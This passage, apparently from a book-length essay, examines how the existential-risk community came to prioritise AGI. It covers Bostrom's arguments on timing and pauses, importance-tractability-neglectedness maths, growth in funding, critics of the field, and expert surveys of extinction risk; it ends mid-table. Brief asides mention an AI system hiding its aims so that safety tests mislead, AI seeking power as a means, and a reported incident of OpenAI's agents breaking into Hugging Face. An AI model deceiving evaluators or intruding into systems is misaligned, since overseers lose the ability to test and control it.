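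Sandberg also argues that a ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas a protective technology may need only one willing funder. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, and they decide independently, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. He calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. The same calculation favours protective technology. If 20 funders each have a 5 per cent chance of supporting a useful vaccine project, and they also decide independently, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will fund it.

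### Telling protection from danger

People also have to know which technologies to speed up, and a technology's effects are hard to predict. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. A civilian funding agency would probably fail to foresee the effects of some inventions too.

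Even people who understand a technology well can disagree about whether it is protective. Nielsen gives the example of President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which was meant to protect the United States from nuclear attack. Many analysts thought it would weaken deterrence, because a country that expected to survive retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Deliberately cooling the planet could limit climate change but might disrupt the Indian monsoon. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended surveillance as a way to enforce regulations, but acknowledged in a note that dictators could use it too. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

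Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable, but thinks people can make them in some cases. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Judgements are also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, because people can learn from early versions. Quantum computers, for example, will be able to break nearly all present encryption once powerful enough, so organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are already developing encryption that can withstand them.

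Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into advice for governments and funders. They divide protective technologies into three types:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, for example, make unauthorised use harder.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does with a virus.
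- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

The approach works only if people can both predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that both are "sometimes viable". They later described the approach more cautiously. The first version of their paper presented it as a principle of responsible innovation, and the 2023 revision called it a consideration, one way of finding options that people should then examine more broadly. The published article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped Bostrom's term.

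These refinements weaken the case for AGI as a protective technology. Sandberg thinks the approach works best for technologies that act directly on a single problem, and poorly for general-purpose ones, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AGI would be the most general technology of all. A vaccine against one family of viruses is a much safer choice than a machine that might develop vaccines, weapons and further machines. Sandberg also warns that there may be dangers even a superintelligence could not handle.

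The approach gives clearer advice about priorities within AI research. Alignment is a safety technology for AI, so researchers should try to solve it before anyone builds a very powerful system. Many alignment researchers now use the idea this way and want safety methods to advance faster than AI's abilities, whether AGI comes before or after nanotechnology.

### Hastening or delaying AGI

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even a very long delay in technological development could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk, because the future at stake is so large. He also recommended developing superintelligence early, but the argument for doing so lost much of its appeal as researchers came to worry more about AI and less about nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders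 whether people's views on which technologies are protective simply follow whichever danger is most talked about. His worry is fair, but AI had also advanced much faster than nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky, once an optimist about rapid progress in AI, changed his view the most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing facilities that support it and research into better AI algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. Others have called for a pause or argued that even a one in ten chance of extinction would justify stopping indefinitely.

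Bostrom's 2026 paper replies to these calls. Critics often compare building AGI to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who must decide whether to risk dying in surgery or certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

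His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

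(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is better if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble the years they already expect to have. People who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people.

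These results differ so much from those of *Astronomical Waste* because Bostrom now counts only the interests of people already alive. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which is 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. If the transition risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every 20 years, this higher rate reduces the best wait from 37 years to none. If the transition risk halved every year, the best wait would be about a year and a half. Someone who also values future generations would not count ordinary deaths as part of the background risk to humanity's survival, and would accept a much longer delay to make extinction less likely.

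Bostrom does not claim to have shown which view is right. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but had left this for future work that "might never get done". The paper therefore does not show that haste would reduce existential risk as the field defines it. Its conclusion also depends on AGI being the only way to extend life greatly in the near future. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident of a major advance against ageing within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI.

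Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about facts. Under his model, too, it is best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain. Bostrom expects researchers to make the transition safer, with the fastest progress coming once a system capable of AGI exists, because they could then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He supposes that a few weeks or months of very rapid progress might follow, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, before improvements became harder to find.

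He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts for months or a few years, though developers would wait longer if tests kept revealing danger. His argument depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. A system able to hide its aims could also make the tests misleading, in which case a last-minute pause would be worth much less than years of research beforehand.

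Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again later. Companies might move their work to less careful countries, or armed forces might take over the work. Chips and algorithms could continue to improve during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, or make a temporary pause permanent, and at worst either outcome could itself be an existential catastrophe.

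Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and several could also follow from the short pause he favours. Rival countries could cheat during a six-month pause as well as a ten-year one, and would have more to gain once AGI was ready to use. Developers would have to stop just when their systems had become most valuable, and Bostrom accepts that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

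## How priority rules, money and people directed research to AGI

The arguments about superintelligence could persuade donors that AGI was dangerous, but donors still had to choose between funding work on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and malaria. Effective altruists made that choice with a simple rule for comparing problems, which favoured large dangers that hardly anyone was working on. In the early 2010s, few dangers fitted that description better than AGI.

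### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the rule around 2013, in work that later became Open Philanthropy. It ranks problems by importance (how much good it would do to solve them), tractability (how much extra effort would achieve) and neglectedness (how little effort they already receive). The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which staff at the Future of Humanity Institute helped to develop, multiplies three fractions:

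good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The fractions stand, in order, for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the percentages cancel out. Neglectedness can vary enormously. An extra $1 million raises total spending by 10 per cent if a problem receives $10 million a year, and by 0.01 per cent if it receives $10 billion.

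The rule assumes diminishing returns, because people usually take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicted that in an area with many different problems, total progress grows with the logarithm of the resources spent. Each doubling of spending then achieves about as much as the doubling before it. If solving the whole problem is worth *V*, spending is *R* and tractability is a constant *b*, the value of one more dollar is

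*V* × *b* ÷ *R*

Doubling the spending on a problem therefore halves the value of an extra dollar. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, one problem is a tenth as important as the other but receives a thousandth as much money.

| | Larger problem | Smaller problem |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving it completely | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Annual spending | $10 billion | $10 million |
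| Share solved by doubling the spending | 1% | 1% |
| Value gained by doubling the spending | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Value per extra million dollars | 0.001 units | 0.1 units |

An extra dollar does 100 times more good if it goes to the smaller problem. This advantage disappears once spending on the smaller problem reaches $1 billion, because that problem is a tenth as important as the larger one and would then receive a tenth as much money.

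Anyone who uses the rule must also decide what counts as good. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, so it judges importance mainly by the effect on future generations. On its scale, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 per cent is as important as ending extreme poverty. A danger that carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction would then be ten times as important as extreme poverty, even before accounting for how little money it received. The organisation calls such comparisons extremely uncertain and accepts that people with other values would make them differently.

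The rule is also easy to apply inconsistently. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a LessWrong post about rough calculations of this kind, warns that people sometimes define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when adding up the spending on it. Someone might count every way in which AI could ruin the future, but include only the budgets of a few alignment charities. If companies and universities spent nine times as much on the same problem, the estimate of value per dollar could be ten times too high. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct efforts and accounts for the rest by lowering the tractability score, which works as long as the person doing the calculation makes that adjustment.

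The assumption of logarithmic returns may not suit alignment either. It makes sense for separate problems, such as different diseases, where solving one is useful even if the rest remain. A partial solution to alignment might be worth very little if a superintelligence could exploit the gaps. In that case, the last research project could be worth far more than the first, and the field's neglect would be a poor reason to prioritise it.

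A problem can also be neglected because well-informed people have looked at it and found nothing to worry about. This was a serious possibility for AI, since most AI experts were unconcerned.

### How AI researchers and donors received *Superintelligence*

Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after it came out in 2014, and that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on dangers from future technologies.

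Machine-learning researchers were much less impressed, and many dismissed the book as philosophy. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared fear of hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also played down the danger. They had spent years defending neural networks while the method was unfashionable, and it had only recently begun to work.

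Other warnings appeared around the same time as the book, so its separate effect is difficult to judge. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, spoke about the danger at a research conference in 2013. He, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark published a newspaper article about it in April 2014, a few months before the book appeared. Russell was an expert, but some machine-learning researchers saw him as belonging to an older school of AI.

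By 2016 the hostility had softened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the subject in terms that machine-learning specialists could use, and a leading conference had held a workshop on it. Bengio now thought it reasonable for a few people to study the risk, although he considered other problems more urgent. *Superintelligence* may therefore have had its largest early effect on philanthropists.

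### A sceptical donor changes his mind

Karnofsky was one of those people, and *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes in unusual detail how he changed his mind. He writes that he first came across the alignment problem in 2007 and found parts of it unconvincing. He wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried, and first guessed that they had good reasons but did not bother to argue with outsiders. One possible reason was that developers could build AI as a tool that only answers questions, rather than an agent that acts on its own.

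He then got to know AI researchers, watched how they and others responded to *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risk combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science, and it was not a problem that researchers needed to solve soon. He no longer took AI researchers' lack of concern as evidence that they had examined the danger and rejected it.

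Karnofsky says that over the same period he also came to see effective altruists as the closest thing his organisation had to a peer group. After reading about past donors who had succeeded mainly by reasoning well, he had also become more willing to trust simple arguments with surprising conclusions, at least until someone found a flaw. He acknowledges that these changes influenced one another. Trusting a community more makes its favourite argument more believable, and a convincing argument is a reason to trust the community that noticed it first.

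Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gives great weight to its leaders' judgement. He says the change was a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund work on AI risk. He also says that he might be wrong. But his new attitude to surprising arguments did not lead the organisation to fund every cause that such arguments supported. When it reviewed atomically precise manufacturing in 2015, for example, it doubted that policy research would achieve much.

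### The main grants

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a donation that Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave the institute $1 million at about the same time, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

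*Democratising Risk* added up Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021. AI had received $196 million, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness $99 million, and other projects on global catastrophic risks $37 million. Some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. Even so, a researcher who wanted a grant to study an existential risk had a better chance with AI, especially since much of the biosecurity money was for ordinary pandemics.

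AI was still a small part of the couple's giving, most of which went to global health. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats an estimate from LessWrong that AI safety received about $336 million between 2017 and 2024, or 12 per cent of Open Philanthropy's total. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gave away over $1 billion that year, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and funders, estimates that about $400 million of the 2025 total went to AI safety, more than in the previous eight years combined. The two estimates may define AI safety differently, but that would not explain such a large increase.

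The bulletin's figures for the five largest funders are partly guesses. For instance, it extrapolates Longview's 2026 total from the first half of the year. It may also count some money twice.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
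| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Total | $525 million | $1.73 billion |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but most of this will go to causes other than AI safety, such as medical research.

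Smaller funders have moved in the same direction. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on the long-term future in general, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund is closing, and a new one devoted to AI will support much of the same work.

Funders also shape the field by deciding which projects should exist. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications. In September 2026 its *Project Tailwind* programme was also advertising for people to found new AI safety organisations, and Coefficient Giving said the world was not ready for transformative AI. Young researchers can learn from such advertisements which career is most likely to pay a salary.

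However, Coefficient Giving still funds its other causes. On 23 July 2026 it announced a $1 billion commitment to charities that GiveWell recommends, most of which work on health in poor countries (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). GiveWell's own grants in 2025 came to $418 million (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Global health charities can therefore expect about as much from Coefficient Giving in 2026 as AI safety organisations can.

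### The rule after the money arrived

The rule that once strongly favoured AI safety now gives a weaker reason to fund it. If the five largest funders spend $1.73 billion in 2026, their spending will be about 3.3 times what it was in 2025. If returns are logarithmic and importance and tractability are unchanged, an extra dollar in 2026 would do only about 30 per cent as much good as one in 2025.

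The fall is much greater over a longer period. Suppose solving a problem would cut the risk of extinction by 10 per cent, and doubling the effort would solve 1 per cent of the problem. On the scales 80,000 Hours uses, one extra person would reduce existential risk by about 0.001 per cent if 100 people already worked on the problem with $10 million a year. With 10,000 people and $1 billion a year, the reduction would be 0.00001 per cent.

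A supporter of AI safety can reply that the other two factors, importance and tractability, have risen. AGI seems closer than it did in 2014, and researchers can now experiment on capable models. This argument is reasonable, but for an extra dollar to be as valuable in 2026 as in 2025, importance multiplied by tractability would have to have grown by a factor of 3.3 in a single year.

Another reply is that safety spending remains tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on making AI more capable, but the formula does not include that comparison. Spending on capabilities can make AI risk more important, by bringing AGI closer, or less tractable, by leaving less time to prepare. It does not change how much a given sum adds to safety research, so counting it under neglectedness as well would count it twice.

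The same reasoning should increase interest in dangers that almost nobody studies. 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million a year. AI safety receives $1.73 billion, so the next dollar would do as much good on the obscure problem even if that problem's importance multiplied by its tractability were only 1/1,730 that of AI safety. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either factor for molecular nanotechnology, so it is unclear whether it meets that threshold. Early funding may also achieve less than the rule implies, because the first few researchers in a field need colleagues before they can make much progress. Still, a funder who follows the rule has more reason to reconsider neglected technologies now than in 2015.

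### The critics' explanation

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then working at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, explain the field's priorities differently. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people must choose whatever is best for the very long-run future. Its ideal future has very advanced technology and an enormous number of happy beings, many of them no longer human. Beard and Torres likewise trace the field's first wave to transhumanists who hoped for such a future.

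These beliefs could direct attention to AGI. Someone who hopes superintelligence will bring immortality and spread life through the galaxy has more to lose if it is badly designed than someone who would be content without it. To someone with these hopes, giving up the technology would also be a catastrophe, so research on how to build it safely seems to be the only acceptable answer. A person who did not share them might fear AGI just as much but prefer to ban it.

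Cremer and Kemp offer evidence that few people hold all of these beliefs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Another survey found that only 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only some of these. Most of the field's main centres are at elite universities or near San Francisco. The 2024 edition of *Democratising Risk* adds that rich donors often also hold advisory positions. Musk, for instance, sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, which Tallinn co-founded.

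Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that it is dangerous for a small and unusual group to have so much influence over decisions that affect everyone. Governments and international bodies had begun to listen to the field. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord. Cremer and Kemp want the public to help judge which risks are worth taking, though they accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct.

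A defender can answer that people do not need a techno-utopian philosophy to worry about AI. If there were a 10 per cent chance that AGI would kill everyone in the next few decades, the expected loss would be about 800 million people now alive, a disaster on almost any view of ethics. The philosophy matters much more when the probability is very low, because the case for acting then depends on the vast number of people who might live in the future. So the reply works only if the probability is fairly high, which many critics deny.

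The history also suggests that transhumanism is not the whole explanation. The field's founders were already transhumanists in 2002, when Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth. They had high hopes for nanotechnology too, expecting it to repair ageing bodies and provide almost unlimited wealth. Because their transhumanism changed little, it cannot by itself explain why AI later overtook nanotechnology, although it may explain why both received so much attention.

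*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025; reissued online February 2026), a critical overview by an artist and researcher, goes further than Cremer and Kemp. Grba thinks that science fiction, quasi-religious longing and commercial hype all feed speculation about AGI. In his view, talk of extinction helps the industry by making AI products seem immensely powerful and drawing attention away from the harm they already do. He complains that researchers prefer to think about AI even though there is much better evidence for other disasters, and he accuses Bostrom of treating superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would arise.

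Some of these charges are stronger than others. AI companies do benefit when people believe their products are powerful, and the heads of several companies have publicly warned of extinction. But the Singularity Institute was warning about superintelligence before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed, so the companies did not invent the fear. *Superintelligence* does discuss several routes to a superintelligent machine, including AI and the copying of human brains, although a reader may find them unconvincing. Better evidence about a danger also doesn't necessarily show that the danger is large. For example, scientists understand asteroid impacts very well, and have found that a big one is unlikely any time soon.

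Grba also argues that software designed for a fixed task would have no reason to choose domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses the main argument for concern, in which an AI system seeks power as a means to some other goal. He is more convincing when he points out that Russell and Tegmark write about aligning AI with human interests as if those interests did not conflict much. Even a perfectly aligned system would have to serve someone, and people disagree about who that should be.

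Other critics focus on the founders' characters. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he made racist claims about intelligence. According to Ough, he did so after learning that Émile Torres, a former longtermist and one of the two historians of the field's three waves, was likely to publish it. Torres and others took the email as support for their view that a form of eugenics underlies longtermism. The episode damaged trust in Bostrom and is relevant to whether people should want him to shape public policy, but not to whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off.

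### A close community and its money

The field's working habits may have helped its ideas spread without enough outside criticism. According to Ough, the Future of Humanity Institute freed its staff from teaching and put less and less pressure on them to publish in journals. A former assistant director told him that the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", while the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals. After the worst of the pandemic, the institute moved into the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute's largest donor was Open Philanthropy.

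People in such a community read the same forums, meet at lunch and apply to the same funders. If ten of them agree about AI, an outsider cannot easily tell whether each has examined the arguments or nine have deferred to the tenth. People who find the arguments weak are also less likely to join, so agreement among those who join is poor evidence that the arguments are good. Agreement among critics has the same weakness, since people who think the field is worthless rarely spend years studying it.

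The same freedom let the institute study a subject that ordinary departments would probably have ignored. Some of the work proved useful by conventional standards. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time there, later helped create the method of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. Developers now use this method for all the major language models.

The donors' connections with AI companies raise a more practical concern. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was new. Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is mostly its share of OpenAI, worth around $130 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a further $40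 billion a year in donations may depend on two AI companies going public.

Much of the money for studying the dangers of AI would therefore come from the success of the companies that create those dangers. This could discourage researchers from recommending a long pause, which would lower the value of the donors' shares. The arrangement can still produce independent work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was among the organisations that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. But researchers who depend on such grants have a reason to be careful that university and government researchers do not have.

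Some donors who feared AGI also supported companies that were trying to build it. Tuna and Moskovitz backed OpenAI and Anthropic when both companies were small and presented safety as their main purpose. Their support may have made the companies more careful, or it may only have helped them move faster.

### Persuasion or selection

If the arguments themselves persuaded people, some people with no stake in them should have changed their minds, and several did. Yudkowsky had hoped to speed up superintelligence before he came to fear it. Karnofsky began as a sceptic with money he could have given to any cause. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, joined to work on global health and was "a bit skeptical" of the interest in AI.

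Hinton and Bengio are more telling examples because they built their careers outside the field and had good reasons to defend their own technology. Both changed their minds after seeing new evidence, as language models improved much faster than most researchers expected, and in 2023 they publicly warned about extinction. LeCun knows the technology as well as they do and still disagrees, so technical expertise does not settle the question.

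The timing also suggests that money did not create the field's interest in AI. AI's share of the field's publications has been fairly steady since about 2010, several years before the first large grants, although the early counts are small and leave out online forums.

Nanotechnology lost ground while AI advanced rapidly, even though it had the same utopian promise and Drexler belonged to the same circle as Yudkowsky. If researchers had chosen dangers only to suit their values and friendships, nanotechnology should have done nearly as well as AI.

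The arguments for prioritising AI are weaker when it is compared with pandemics and nuclear war. Both are real dangers with a long record, and there is plenty of useful work to do on them. The gap between AI and these subjects probably comes less from the arguments than from the donors' values, their trust in a particular group of advisers, and the many people in the field who already knew about computers. Ord's estimate that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics could justify a gap, but he belongs to the same community, so his estimate is not an independent check.

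A better test would give randomly chosen people with no connection to the field time to study the best arguments for and against each danger. If they ranked AI as highly as the field's members do, the arguments would probably be the main reason for the field's ranking. If they ranked it much lower, the field's members would have to explain what they knew that the participants had failed to learn. The result would still depend on who prepared the material, so critics and supporters would need to write it together.

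A simpler test would be for funders to publish in advance which findings would lead them to spend less on AI, since outsiders who see the grants growing currently have little way of knowing this. Obvious examples would be slower progress towards AGI, or several years in which safety methods kept working as models became more capable.

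## How the field puts probabilities on technologies without a track record

Ord judged AI to be about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, which could justify spending more on reducing the risk from AI. He had no past cases to count, because neither has ever caused an existential catastrophe. An insurer can price a driver's risk from the records of millions of other drivers, but anyone estimating the probability of extinction by AGI has to rely on opinion, or split the event into steps and estimate each one. Published figures for AI run from 1 in 200,000 to more than 1 in 10.

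### One person's estimate

In 2002 Bostrom described a direct and an indirect way to estimate humanity's chances. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and subtract the total from one. The indirect way is to reason from general facts, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which does not require guesses about future machines. After considering both, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher.

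Bostrom called this his subjective opinion and showed no calculation. He thought the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the true figure were about 1 per cent, so his argument did not depend much on the number. He also warned that films and novels may distort such judgements. People find a scenario more believable when they have often seen it, and few stories end with everyone suddenly dead, so people may underestimate the chance of that outcome.

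Rees's even odds, Bostrom's 25 per cent and Ord's total of 1 in 6 are estimates for different events. Rees estimated the odds of present civilisation surviving, while Bostrom and Ord counted only existential catastrophes. Ord limited his estimate to a hundred years, and Bostrom gave no end date.

The time period matters just as much in newer estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ord's figure for AI was also 10 per cent, but over a century, which is equivalent to about 1 per cent per decade. A constant risk of 10 per cent per decade would amount to about 65 per cent over a century. Hinton said the same month that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable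 estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

An expert can explain the reasons for such a figure, as Ord did at book length, and readers can dispute them. It is much harder to see why those reasons lead to 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30.

### Surveys of experts

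Asking many people should cancel out some individual quirks, but not those they share. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2008 Oxford survey informally at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction before 2100 were 19 per cent from any cause, 5 per cent each from AI and nanotechnology weapons, 2 per cent from engineered pandemics and 1 per cent from nuclear war. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably not typical even of scientists.

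The group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger and less specialised sample since 2016. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer from 1,321 people was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

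AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that the median answer had doubled to 10 per cent, although the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents answered at least 10 per cent. If about two dozen of those had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would have fallen below 10.

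Who replies may matter more. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, or busy sceptics less willing. On the other hand, the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find its sample. Selection can make a large difference. For example, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began, and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent.

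AI Impacts checks for the effect of wording by assigning people at random to different versions of the question. It reports in its *FAQ* that the three versions each produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. One version covered only the next hundred years. The chance that something will ever happen is at least as high as the chance that it will happen within a century, so AI Impacts treats 5 per cent as a minimum for the typical respondent. The similar medians mean that the result can't be blamed on one badly worded question, but they cannot show that the respondents know the answer.

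### When AGI will arrive

The same surveys ask when machines will match people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early example, found that the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50 per cent by 2040–2050 and 90 per cent by 2075. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

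| AI Impacts survey | Year by which researchers expected an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023, when language models became widely known, so researchers were at least revising their estimates in response to events.

Their answers are not consistent, however. When AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large. People may picture a clever program when they read "tasks" and a world without jobs when they read "occupations".

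In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of their field on at least 90 per cent of useful tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier.

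Multiplying the two answers gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60 per cent chance by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is somewhere between those years, not 2050 itself. That is later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, although the LEAP definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet. The groups of people and the wording both differ, and either difference could move the answer by ten years or more.

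The Forecasting Research Institute also asks LEAP's panel to predict what the panel itself will agree on, because someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* and the report it introduced after readers objected that the institute had misdescribed the answers to one such question.

### The tournament of 2022

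*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make people think harder about extinction than they might in a survey, where they can answer a question in a few seconds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of two years or less. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons.

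The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of all people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar (2023).

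| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
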